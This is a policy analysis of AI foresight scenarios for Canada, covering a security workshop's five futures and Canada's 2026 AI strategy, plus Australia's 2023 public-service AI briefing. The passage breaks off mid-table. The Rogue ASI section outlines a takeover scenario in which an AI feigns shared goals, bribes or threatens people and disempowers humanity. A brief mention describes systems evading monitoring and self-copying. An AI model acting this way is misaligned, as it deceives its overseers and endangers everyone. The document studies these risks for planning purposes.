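In *AI Stall*, AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026, and nobody expects AGI before 2050. But it is much more reliable, and cheap enough for anyone with a phone. The economy grows, and the extra tax revenue pays for retraining. Criminals and terrorists have the same tools as everyone else, and attackers gain more than defenders in cybersecurity and biology because defenders adopt AI slowly. The authors consider the stall in capabilities highly unrealistic, but use it to set a lower bound and to separate the effects of wider use from the effects of better AI.

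*Precarious Precipice* assumes that AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2022 to 2026. In this scenario, agents can complete tasks that would take an expert hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and elsewhere. The AI still lacks a few abilities needed for AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, while one that adopts it too fast becomes dependent on systems that may fail together. People may also gradually lose their say over the economy and politics as AI makes more of the decisions, which researchers call *gradual disempowerment*. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. No country can easily choose a safe middle course alone, because its competitors have the same incentives.

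The report also mentions a version in which governments create the plateau on purpose by banning AGI and ASI worldwide. According to the report, a ban would be difficult to maintain, but such a world could be very prosperous and much safer. Of the futures in the report, this is the closest to one its authors would like.

In *Hypercompetition*, two or more groups control superintelligences of similar strength. In one version, the groups are five companies, two of them American and two Chinese, each run by a chief executive and a few colleagues whom governments can no longer restrain. In another, the American and Chinese governments have one superintelligence each. The main risk is a war fought with weapons that the superintelligences have designed, most likely in the early period when each side is unsure of the other's strength. The scenario also allows for a better outcome, in which both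 superintelligences advise their owners, correctly, that peace is in their interest.

*Hyperpower* has one controllable ASI, whose owner uses it to sabotage every rival project. An elected government could use the ASI for everyone's benefit, but the danger is permanent tyranny, because a faction that controlled both the ASI and the army would have nothing to fear from courts or voters. The authors therefore argue that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body ran the ASI. Its members would include rival military powers, which could threaten to retaliate if one of them tried to seize the ASI.

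In *Rogue ASI*, nobody controls the AI. Cautious companies build safer systems but lose the race to reckless ones. The winning system has its own goals but pretends to share its makers', and it offers useful inventions and advice to gain time. It pays, threatens or persuades people to act for it until it has robot factories that can build more robot factories. It then kills or disempowers humanity, which has become an obstacle, and takes the planets apart for energy and computing power. According to the scenario, this expansion could be worthless from a human point of view if the system had no conscious experience.

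Some of the scenarios support their conclusions better than others. *Hypercompetition* and *Hyperpower* show what could go wrong even if scientists solved the control problem, which is useful because people often discuss AI safety as though control were the only difficulty. *Rogue ASI* contains much more detail than its argument supports. Its core claims are that a system could outthink the people in charge of it and could have different goals from theirs. The robot factories and dismantled planets illustrate these claims but are not evidence for them, and officials who find such details absurd may reject the claims as well.

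### What the participants said

The appendix covers seven discussions, because *Hypercompetition* had separate versions for companies and states and *Hyperpower* had separate versions for the United States and China. Each group took its scenario as given, so alarm about a scenario does not mean that anyone expected it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that "some" or "several" people held a view, without giving numbers.

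The group on *AI Stall* still saw security risks in the scenario. One participant said that "adoption will entirely change the national security landscape" even without better technology. The group worried that security services would miss important shifts out of institutional habit, and that many organisations would depend on the same few AI systems, so one failure could affect them all. It also worried that job losses could cause unrest at a time when any angry individual had access to powerful tools.

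In the *Precarious Precipice* discussion, participants feared that people would forget how to do tasks by hand after machines had done them for years, including tasks in infrastructure and supply chains. Some expected AI to make people more productive at work, but others replied that employers would demand more of them. The group proposed licences for developing and deploying AI, and an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation.

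The two *Hyperpower* discussions differed most. In the American version, some participants thought an ASI might solve all of humanity's problems, while others objected that many problems persist for lack of political will, not ideas. Participants saw a nuclear attack as the first danger, since a rival might strike before the gap became too large. They noted that the mere belief that a country was close to ASI could start a conflict. They also discussed a coup, and a government that pretends to destroy its ASI but secretly keeps developing it.

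The group discussing a Chinese ASI identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several participants described the United States as Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some answered that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side.

The contrast matters because the report warns against any single country controlling an ASI. If the danger is unchecked power, an alliance offers Canada limited protection, since an American president or chief executive with an ASI would no longer need allies. A participant in the closing session observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI, which fits the report's warning better than faith in a friendly superpower does. Canadian officials may still have good reasons to fear one owner more than the other, such as differences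 in how the two governments treat their own citizens.

Participants disagreed about whether preparing for *Rogue ASI* would help. Many doubted it because people might not even be able to imagine what a superintelligence would do. Others suggested negotiating with it. Some considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. In the closing session, several people wanted to look for things a superintelligence would be bad at instead of assuming it was unbeatable. The *Rogue ASI* group preferred to use international agreements to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable ASI.

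Participants also asked for objective measures of AI progress, with a planned response for each threshold. This is among the most practical ideas in the appendix, because officials cannot tell from a scenario alone whether it has begun, but could use a list of measures to decide when to put a plan into effect. The report does not provide such a list.

### Is a 5% chance enough?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not say how likely each scenario is. They argue that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for it. The argument has four premises:

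1. The chance that someone builds AGI or ASI within five years is at least about 5%.
2. If someone did, the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of a world war, permanent tyranny or human extinction.
3. Plans made in advance would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.
4. The plans would cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

The report gives the third premise the least attention, but a calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the chance of ASI is 5%, an ASI would have a 10% chance of costing Canada C$3 trillion (roughly a year's GDP), and good plans would reduce the chance of this loss by a hundredth. The plans would then be worth 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 × C$3 trillion, or C$150 million, which would pay for a planning office for many years. If they reduced the risk by only a ten-thousandth, they would be worth C$1.5 million, or a few salaries. These figures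 are invented, and they leave out people outside Canada and future generations, whom extinction would also affect. But they show that a government has to consider what its plans would achieve as well as how likely the danger is.

This is awkward for Canada because the laboratories most likely to build an ASI are in other countries. Balkan Devlen, of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, addressed this problem in a 2026 expert forum, *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, to which da Mota also contributed. Devlen argues that a country which will not build AGI has all the more reason to shape the rules while it can, because otherwise other people's decisions will govern it. This gives Canada a strong interest in the rules, but not necessarily much influence over them. Canada can still make some preparations without anyone's permission, such as keeping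 paper backups or planning how to run hospitals if the internet has to be shut down.

Another objection is that many other remote risks could equally justify officials' time. Policy Horizons alone listed 35 disruptions, including a world war and a civil war in the United States, and ministers cannot treat everything with a 5% chance as urgent. Even da Mota, writing in the forum after leaving CIGI, said AI's greatest security risk was its power to change how people obtain and check knowledge, and he did not mention superintelligence. A short article on a set question is weak evidence of his overall priorities, but it shows that people who take ASI seriously can still prefer to spend additional money on other risks.

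The best reply in the paper is that much of the preparation is useful anyway. Stronger cyber defences, better detection of new diseases and protection for whistleblowers would help in nearly every future. One participant compared this to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. This is a good argument for a shared list of precautions, but not for measures that make sense only if ASI is near, which have to compete with preparations for earthquakes, pandemics and war. However, very few other risks on a government's list could kill everyone, which is a good reason to rank ASI above most risks with the same probability.

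The 5% estimate is also open to challenge. It relies on prediction markets, whistleblowers, independent experts and statements by AI companies, which the paper acknowledges may be exaggerated. None of these sources can measure the probability of something that has never happened. But uncertainty about a probability does not make it small, and an official who is unsure whether the chance is 2% or 40% has more reason to plan than one who is certain it is 2%. Nor does the argument multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm, which would be suspect because such reasoning can justify almost anything. People buy fire insurance against events much less likely than 5%.

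By December 2026, a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 looks too low. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies miss such targets, and automated research would not guarantee AGI. Still, a government that put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 5% would need to explain convincingly what would stop it.

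### What the authors recommend

The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or ASI within five years. The specific measures are of two kinds. "No regrets" measures would help in all or several futures, and include reporting AI incidents, limiting AI in key military decisions and keeping copies of essential knowledge in case of an internet shutdown. "Necessary bets", such as an income support system for extreme job losses, are mainly for one scenario. Organisers of a similar forum in Washington in September 2025 also asked for no-regrets actions and for warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

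Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to start both the no-regrets measures and the bets as soon as possible, because AI could advance too suddenly for a government to prepare afterwards. The usual advice would be to keep the bets in reserve. Their approach is reasonable for measures that take years to build, such as a treaty or a monitoring system, but it is harder to follow where the bets conflict. For *AI Stall*, they would remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption. For *Precarious Precipice*, they would set international limits on adoption in critical areas and, if necessary, on how much of society is automated. A government could negotiate the power to impose limits while encouraging adoption in the meantime, but it would eventually have to decide which scenario it was in.

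The most far-reaching proposal is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or ASI until a "legitimate and qualified" process finds the global risk tolerable. Scientists would define the capability levels above which a developer needs authorisation and estimate the benefits and risks of each proposed system. Citizens and civil society would help decide how much risk is acceptable. The United States and China would both have to take part. If they refused, other countries could prepare an agreement for them to join later.

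The report attributes this proposal to participants, but the appendix supports only part of it. The *Rogue ASI* group concluded that nothing would justify risking humanity's future on uncontrolled ASI, but it said nothing about AGI. The proposal also covers AGI, which makes sense if AGI turns into ASI almost at once. If AGI could last for years under human control, banning it would give up large benefits to avoid a danger that was still years away. The judgement that AGI would quickly become ASI was the reason the workshop skipped AGI, and it also affects how much the proposal would prohibit.

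The 5% argument is often a poor guide to this proposal because it concerns the cost of making plans, and a moratorium might cost far more. But most of that cost would arise only if ASI were within reach. If nobody could build it before 2050, a ban in the 2030s would prevent little of value beyond research near the limit, and inspectors would be the main expense. If somebody could build it next year, a ban would give up enormous benefits and avoid enormous dangers. A low probability of ASI therefore reduces both the expected cost and the expected benefit of a moratorium, so the decision depends mainly on whether people could control ASI. The paper expresses doubt that they could on a short timeline, since research on control is not keeping up. If they could not, the case for a moratorium is strong.

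Making one work would be much harder. The authors recommend that AGI be "appropriately defined" but do not give a definition that an inspector could apply. No existing body has the authority to decide what level of risk the world should tolerate. In *Precarious Precipice*, most states and even large companies have their own advanced models, and some of these might need only limited changes to become AGI, so inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations. The authors deliberately ignored political feasibility. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine suddenly made governments willing to do things that had seemed impossible.

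Some evidence suggests that security professionals outside the workshop are also uneasy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey, and the respondents included retired American officers and former under secretaries. They were not asked to choose between a moratorium and its alternatives, so the result shows concern about the present course but not agreement on a remedy.

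### The 2030 markers in December 2026

*Precarious Precipice* predicts that by 2030, agents will be able to complete, on their own, complex tasks that would take a human expert "several hours or days" in fields with clear rules and measurable results, such as coding and engineering.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures almost exactly this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, commonly 50%. The figure for GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. METR then added longer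 tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The agents that the authors expected in 2030 therefore exist in 2026. Their marker was already cautious when they published it. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If that pace continued from GPT-5, agents would be able to complete tasks of roughly ten working weeks by the beginning of 2030. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

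Results on everyday work are much less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times longer than Google's. Judgement is another weakness. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

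The result holds despite these findings, because the marker covers only fields where success is easy to measure and does not specify how often an agent must succeed. But the findings mean that a security service could not safely give an agent a full week of an analyst's work. The service would still be right to assume that a hostile group could let an agent search for software flaws for days, since an attacker can discard the failures and needs only one success.

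A second marker, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, is also appearing. METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. The evidence is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Precarious Precipice*, harder obstacles cancel out this kind of help. Whether they will in reality is probably the most important question about the scenario, because it determines whether AI reaches a long plateau or becomes ASI.

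*AI Stall* has held up less well. The report's grid of combinations puts AI in 2030 at a level similar to 2025, while its description of the scenario puts it only slightly above 2026. The first version is already wrong, and AI could return to its 2025 level only if a disaster destroyed models and data centres. The time horizons METR measures rose from about two hours in August 2025 to about a week in November 2026. METR changed its tasks in between, but that cannot explain so large an increase.

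The second version is still possible, since progress could stop tomorrow. But the world would then have the agents of *Precarious Precipice* and several years to make them cheaper and more reliable and put them to use. The scenarios include moderate to high job losses in a stall and extreme losses in *Precarious Precipice*, but those estimates can no longer be so far apart. A department that wants a cautious baseline for 2030 should now assume that agents can work for days, and estimate unemployment and cyberattacks on that basis.

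## Canada's 2026 AI strategy compared with the scenarios

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, published Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. This was four months after Policy Horizons Canada's scenarios and more than a year after the security workshop. The strategy's main aim is to get many more Canadians to use AI. The 50-page document does not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control, scenarios, foresight or Policy Horizons.

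### What the government plans

Under the strategy's six pillars, the government will protect Canadians from AI's harms, teach them to use it, spread it through the economy, build computing infrastructure under Canadian control, help Canadian AI companies grow, and form alliances with other democracies. Even safety appears mainly as a condition for adoption, because people will not use technology they consider dangerous. The full text calls the third pillar "Powering Shared Prosperity", but ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls it "Powering AI adoption".

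About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government wants 60% to use it by 2034, and expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It will also spend C$50 million on expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tracks risks and tests models. Manjengwa (2026) notes in *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy* that this is roughly 2% of a package of more than C$2.3 billion, and that Britain launched its own institute with over three times as much.

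The 60% target is less ambitious than it looks, because Canada will reach it whether or not the strategy works if the recent trend continues. Wyonch's figure for 2026 was 19%, so the share has to grow by about five percentage points a year, and it has recently been growing by six or seven. Growth may slow, since 78% of the businesses that do not use AI told Statistics Canada that they could not see how it would help them.

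### The nearest the strategy comes to advanced AI

The strategy comes closest to discussing loss of control in a short profile of LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing AI that is safe by design and could oversee the agents that leading laboratories deploy. ISED describes LawZero's mission as ensuring that "increasingly capable AI remains aligned with human interests", which is the control problem. However, the profile is in the chapter on Canadian business champions, beside one of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses and governments. The government promises to support research on models "built with safety at their core" but does not give an amount.

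In the chapter on protection, the government promises to work with AI companies and allies against cyber and national security threats from "advanced AI systems". The phrase could refer to criminals' use of AI or to AI that acts by itself. The neighbouring measures deal with fraud, extortion and cyber defence, so ISED probably had human attackers in mind.

ISED also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this as a sign of low trust, which it says is holding back adoption, and does not consider whether the threat might be real. Policy Horizons similarly discussed stories about extinction in 2025 only as a possible cause of mistrust.

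The government promises to keep reviewing the plan because AI is moving "faster than any strategy can anticipate". It does not say when it will review the plan, who will be responsible or what would trigger a change. Participants in the security workshop had asked for measures of AI progress with a planned response for each threshold, which would have let auditors check whether the government was keeping its promise.

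ISED may have made these omissions because it was writing a public document to build confidence in AI, and because planning for superintelligence belongs with the security agencies. That division of labour would be reasonable if the agencies are doing the planning, but the strategy does not refer to any such work. Different time horizons do not explain the omissions, since the adoption target runs to 2034, four years past the date of the workshop's scenarios, and the most capable AI in the strategy is the agent, which businesses can already buy.

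### Comparing the main themes

| Theme | Policy Horizons' scenarios | Workshop scenarios | *AI for All* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and privacy | People trust AI too much and lose their privacy | More reliable AI spreads faster | New privacy law, labels for AI content, certification of products |
| Redress for automated decisions | Victims cannot find out who is responsible | Hardly covered | Human oversight in government, little on private decisions |
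| Jobs | Lower wages and more checking of AI's work | Moderate to extreme losses | Up to 250,000 new jobs, no estimate of losses |
| Productivity | Human review may cancel out the gains | Large gains | GDP 3% higher |
| Misuse | Fraud, manipulation, surveillance | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, terrorism | Deepfakes, fraud, election interference, cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Central to *Rogue ASI*, gradual in *Precarious Precipice* | Only in the description of LawZero |

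The strategy and Policy Horizons agree about privacy but worry about opposite problems with trust. ISED is concerned that Canadians trust AI too little, since Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in one survey. In *Algorithms in the shadows*, people come to harm because they trust it too much. In one example, a park sign tells hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear, because several people have been hurt after following its advice. Certification and AI literacy training could help with both problems if officials are willing to refuse certificates and the courses also teach people when not to use AI. The government has set numerical targets for how many people it trains and how many businesses adopt AI, but none for how reliable the AI should be.

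ISED acknowledges that AI will make important decisions about people in hiring, lending, health care and public services. The government promises to keep a person involved in its own "meaningful decisions" and to update the law to protect vulnerable groups from biased algorithms. It does not promise an explanation, an appeal or a human review to people rejected by a bank or landlord. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, which ISED had received, recommended changes to privacy law, including mandatory human review of important automated decisions, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. The strategy gives only the aims of the new privacy law, so the law itself could still include a right to human review.

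The strategy's target of 250,000 jobs is about 1% of Canada's labour force of more than 22 million, and the strategy doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate. ISED notes that entry-level roles are shrinking, and it plans up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people, half of them through existing student programmes. Manjengwa argues that AI could eliminate 10,000 or 10 million jobs in the next year, and that the government should prepare for a range of scenarios. Ten million would be nearly half the labour force, which seems far too high for a single year. But the advice to prepare for a range is sound, and ISED could have started with either set of scenarios.

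ISED's productivity figures are hard to reconcile. ISED equates a 3% increase with nearly C$200 billion, but Canada's GDP is roughly C$3 trillion, so 3% would be worth about C$90 billion a year. The larger figure may be a total for several years. Policy Horizons' warning about human bottlenecks also applies to the government's plans for public services, because officials will still review the important decisions. AI would save the time officials now spend preparing files, but any further gain would require them to review faster or review fewer decisions.

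On misuse, the strategy and the workshop report conflict most over open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The government wants Canada to lead an international effort to fund it, while the workshop report recommended limiting the spread of systems that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. Two days before the strategy came out, according to Manjengwa, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute published a demonstration of a computer worm that uses a free AI model to write a new attack for each target. It compromised nearly three-quarters of their test network in a week. Vector is one of the three national AI institutes that the strategy supports.

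Open-source AI has advantages for Canada, because outsiders can inspect it and no foreign government can switch off a copy that a Canadian hospital runs on its own computers. The government could keep most of these advantages by having the AI Safety Institute test powerful models before the government helps fund or distribute them. The strategy includes both the institute and the open-source programme but does not connect them.

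To address loss of control, the workshop report proposed a worldwide ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Canada could back Cohere's business software and still support such a ban, but it would have to persuade other countries, and the strategy's chapter on alliances is mostly about markets, shared infrastructure and technical standards. Manjengwa objects that nothing else in the strategy will matter if people lose control of agents with access to critical infrastructure. This objection shows that the government should have considered the risk. But it applies to almost any plan that ignores a possible catastrophe, so it does not show how much Canada should spend on preventing one.

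### Would 60% still be a good target?

GO-Science's stress test is a good way to check the adoption target, here against one scenario from each set.

In *Algorithms in the shadows*, businesses have rushed to adopt cheap AI, so Canada probably reaches the 60% adoption target well before 2034. A landlord whose software rejects good tenants counts towards the total, while a lender that finds its system is biased and switches it off lowers it. Ministers could announce that they had met their target while the courts were filling up with complaints. The target needs to change. The government could count only businesses whose systems meet a reliability standard, although this would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. It would be simpler to publish the number of complaints, serious errors and abandoned systems next to the adoption figure.

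*Precarious Precipice* gives the government a much better reason to encourage adoption, because a country that lags behind becomes poorer and weaker than its rivals. But a country can also depend on AI too much, and in a count of businesses that use AI, a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an electricity company that lets agents run the grid. Policy Horizons Canada illustrated the danger with a fictional news post in which one faulty update disables more than a million robots because dozens of manufacturers relied on the same supplier. In this world, Canada might want 90% of bakeries to use AI, but want electricity companies to use it only if they could run the grid for a week without it. So the target needs to change in this scenario too, with different goals for different sectors and limits on the most critical uses.

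Both scenarios suggest that Canada could inexpensively improve its strategy by measuring what businesses use AI for and what happens when it fails. Statistics Canada already has a programme for tracking AI's effects, which the government plans to use.

The scenarios are also useful for testing the opposite policy. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, argued in July 2026 that Canada should slow the development of AI systems or pause their adoption until there is conclusive evidence that they are safe and effective in a given context. This policy would prevent a great deal of harm in *Algorithms in the shadows*. In *Precarious Precipice*, a long pause would leave Canada far behind countries that did not wait, and conclusive evidence might never arrive because the systems would keep changing. A pause limited to decisions about people's homes, jobs and benefits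 would do better in both scenarios.

### Did the scenarios influence the strategy?

Neither the strategy nor the official summary of the consultation that preceded it cites the scenarios. The government published the summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). Policy Horizons' scenarios came out just afterwards, so the summary could have cited only the earlier insights.

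The government also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports. A BetaKit journalist read all 348 pages, and the resulting article mentions no foresight work. But the article lists only about three ideas from each member, so it could easily have left out a citation of such work.

The workshop has been cited at least once outside government. In August 2026 the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) published the expert forum in which Devlen argued that Canada should plan for AGI, and the forum cites the workshop in support of that argument. The citation is weak evidence that the workshop report reached new readers, because da Mota, who co-wrote the report, also contributed to the forum. The forum also says that more than 30 MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority, but it does not attribute this to the workshop.

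The workshop also reasonably qualifies for the middle grade of influence, use in a process, because security officials spent a day working through its scenarios with the Privy Council Office as co-host. That process concerned national security, however, and no public document connects it with ISED's strategy. Policy Horizons can show that senior officials guided its project, but not that they later used the results.

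One way the workshop's hosts could have influenced the strategy is through Shelly Bruce, a distinguished fellow at CIGI. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists her in its security group. According to BetaKit, she recommended better cybersecurity, a security role for the AI Safety Institute, and an offer to host the next major international meeting on AI safety and security. A security expert could have made all three recommendations without having heard of the workshop or the scenarios.

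There is no public evidence that the scenarios changed a decision, which would be the highest grade of evidence. Such evidence could be a minister saying that the scenarios led to the safety institute's extra money, or a department reporting in its annual plan that it had redesigned a retraining programme after testing it against *Automation's ripples and riptides*. The closest public statement comes from Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whom Manjengwa quotes as saying that the government had to be open to AI's opportunities and "candid about concerns". This remark is too general to show that the scenarios influenced him.

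### Other sources of the same themes

The consultation explains the shared themes better. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 people, who raised privacy, bias, job losses and the need for human oversight. Respondents also asked for risk-based certification, and the strategy includes a certification programme. This match is stronger evidence than a general concern about privacy, because certification is a specific measure that Policy Horizons' scenarios do not propose. Geist (2026) had predicted in February that public concern about trust and safety would lead the government towards audits, transparency and risk-based regulation.

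The consultation is also an imperfect guide to public opinion. ISED sorted the answers with help from several AI models, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* points out that the official summary does not show how many people held each view. Hemmadi (2026) reported that the task force disagreed about regulation, with industry groups preferring light regulation and academics wanting legislation immediately. ISED could therefore have found support for quite different strategies in the same material.

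LawZero's place in the strategy also has a simpler explanation than foresight, which is that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, was in the task force's security group with Bruce. Ramadori proposed that middle powers form a coalition to develop AI, an idea that resembles the strategy's alliance with Germany. Although LawZero's purpose is to make advanced AI safe, he also added to the pressure for businesses to adopt AI faster, telling The Logic that Canadian companies risked losing to foreign competitors that used it.

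Federal officials and MPs knew of concerns about advanced AI before either exercise. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) warned of sudden leaps in capability. A witness before a committee of the House of Commons of Canada recalled warning the committee two years earlier about systems that could evade monitoring, rewrite their own code and copy themselves. That warning related to an AI bill that failed in the previous Parliament, so it came before the workshop. If the government had included loss of control in the strategy, this testimony would have been as plausible a source as the scenarios.

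The emphasis on adoption probably came from the government. ISED asked the public how to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI", not whether faster adoption was a good idea. Many respondents still urged caution and warned against deploying AI too early. The strategy contains safeguards that respond to some of their concerns, but its main aim is to accelerate safe adoption, as in ISED's question.

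## Australia's 2023 briefing on AI in public services

In October 2023, PM&C, the Australian Prime Minister's department, published its first Long-term Insights Briefing, on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services. Its four scenarios are set between 2028 and 2033. The most capable AI in them is a digital double that claims benefits on a citizen's behalf, and none of them includes AGI. The Canadian exercises were mainly for officials and experts, but PM&C also showed its scenarios to charities and community groups to find out what people would object to.

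### Why PM&C chose trustworthiness

The series was part of a reform of the Australian Public Service (APS). Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, announced it in October 2022, and PM&C's reform office ran the AI briefing as a pilot from June to September 2023, according to the Canberra news site Riotact (2023). The reforms were meant to make officials better at thinking about the long-term effects of their work. The *Public Service Amendment Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation) later made this a legal value for public servants, called stewardship. The Act's definition of stewardship matches a sentence in the briefing nearly word for word. However, the bill was already before Parliament when the briefing came out, so the wording probably comes from the reform programme and does not show that the briefing influenced the law.

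Trust was an obvious subject to ask about in 2023 because ChatGPT had started a public debate about AI and a Royal Commission had just reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Robodebt used a flawed calculation method, and the government quickly demanded money from many people who did not owe it. PM&C states that the briefing is not a response to Robodebt, which used a simple algorithm rather than AI. But the department expected most people to ignore this distinction and judge the government's use of AI by Robodebt.

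PM&C distinguishes trust, an attitude people have towards an agency, from trustworthiness, a quality of the agency itself that PM&C divides into integrity, competence, performance and empathy. The distinction is sensible because an agency controls its own conduct but not what people think of it. However, surveys and workshops mostly record attitudes, so they provide limited evidence of trustworthiness. People could trust a friendly chatbot that gives them wrong advice, and PM&C's methods would not have revealed the mistake.

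### Who took part

PM&C first held focus groups with community organisations and separate workshops with experts. It then brought the two groups together for a scenarios workshop run by the Futures Hub of the Australian National University's National Security College. PM&C's *Summary of insights from the stakeholder engagement and future scenarios workshops* counts 91 participants in all, from 15 community organisations, nine bodies representing academia, industry and young people, and 16 government agencies. PM&C favoured organisations that represent women or help people in difficulty, because women, unemployed people, people with disability and First Nations people distrust public services more than average. The university also reviewed the research literature.

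The briefing also draws on more than 5,000 responses to two surveys. PM&C's *Summary of survey results* explains that officials added three multiple-choice questions to a national survey on trust in democracy, which 5,039 people answered, and weighted the results to match the population. The other survey was an open consultation with 135 responses. A third of its respondents called themselves well informed about AI, whereas only 15% of the national sample claimed to know AI very well or completely. Most of the briefing's quotations from the public come from the open consultation, so they reflect an unusually interested group.

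### The four scenarios

The team listed forces that could shape public services, ranked them and combined their possible outcomes into scenarios. It described these as "caricatures" meant to provoke a reaction. At least two groups discussed each scenario.

*High personalisation and intervention* is set in 2031. The government has spent five years consulting the public and is now about five years behind other developed countries. A single online "room" handles everything from passports to taxes. People who share nearly all their data, including their bank transactions, heart rate and mood, can have NewYou, a digital twin that thinks and acts like them and finds benefits they did not know about. People who share little get a basic service, with offices only in major cities. Anyone can leave, but the AI models cannot unlearn their data. Participants liked the idea of telling the government their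 story only once, but pointed out that the online room would be a single point of failure. They also wanted to be able to correct their data and have the government forget it.

In *Climate's influence on the system*, set in 2033, fires, droughts and cyclones occupy most of the government's staff. AI processes applications for passports, unemployment benefits and disability support from start to finish. People identify themselves by voice, face or a "breath-print" that detects DNA. Those who refuse must apply for an appointment with a human and wait behind disaster victims, the acutely ill and victims of crime. Participants agreed that people in a crisis should come first, but did not think that those who prefer a human should get slower service. Meeting both wishes would require more staff, which the scenario rules out.

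*AI making public services healthy* also takes place in 2031. The government is working with makers of fitness devices to detect early signs of illness through watches, clothes, beds and car seats. The data suggest that illness in cities will halve within a decade and that public health spending will fall by 60%. Regional areas lack the necessary infrastructure, so the government plans to run their hospitals with models trained on city patients. Commentators want people who keep their data private to pay more for health care. Participants called it coercive to make access depend on accepting the technology. They also expected impersonal, automated services to further damage trust among First Nations communities.

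*Public private partnerships* is set in 2028. Privacy rules, ethical standards and old computer systems have slowed the government down, so it pays companies with leading AI models to match people with services. The fictional GoogelSoft offers excellent personal service to customers who buy its devices and let it constantly collect data about them. Other companies offer a plainer service that uses anonymised data or data the government stores in Australia. Participants did not trust companies to use data only for the stated purpose. They wanted the government to develop the AI itself, or at least to hold companies to its own standards.

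Some of these reactions were predictable, since people will probably object to a scenario that charges them for keeping their medical data private. Each scenario also changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether participants disliked the monitoring, the companies or the surcharge. The health scenario is the most informative because it includes a valuable benefit, half as much illness. Participants still had serious objections to it, although PM&C does not report how many objected or whether anyone would have accepted the trade.

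Surprisingly, the AI works well in all four scenarios. It is quick and predictable, and the harm comes mostly from the terms on which people can use it. The main exceptions are the regional hospitals, where models trained on city patients may be wrong, and criminals who forge biometric data. In Robodebt, by contrast, the calculation itself was wrong. Participants were not asked in any scenario what they would need if an AI system wrongly refused them a payment, which is probably the most useful question a benefits agency could have asked.

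### What the scenarios added to the surveys

PM&C reached four main conclusions, which it calls insights. It presents one scenario with the first, one with the second and two with the fourth.

| Insight | Evidence from the surveys | What the scenarios added |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs integrity | 73% consider protecting personal information very important, and 67% say the same of transparency | People want to correct their data and be forgotten |
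| AI should not reduce empathy | Written comments ask the government to keep face-to-face services | People who want a human should not have to wait longer |
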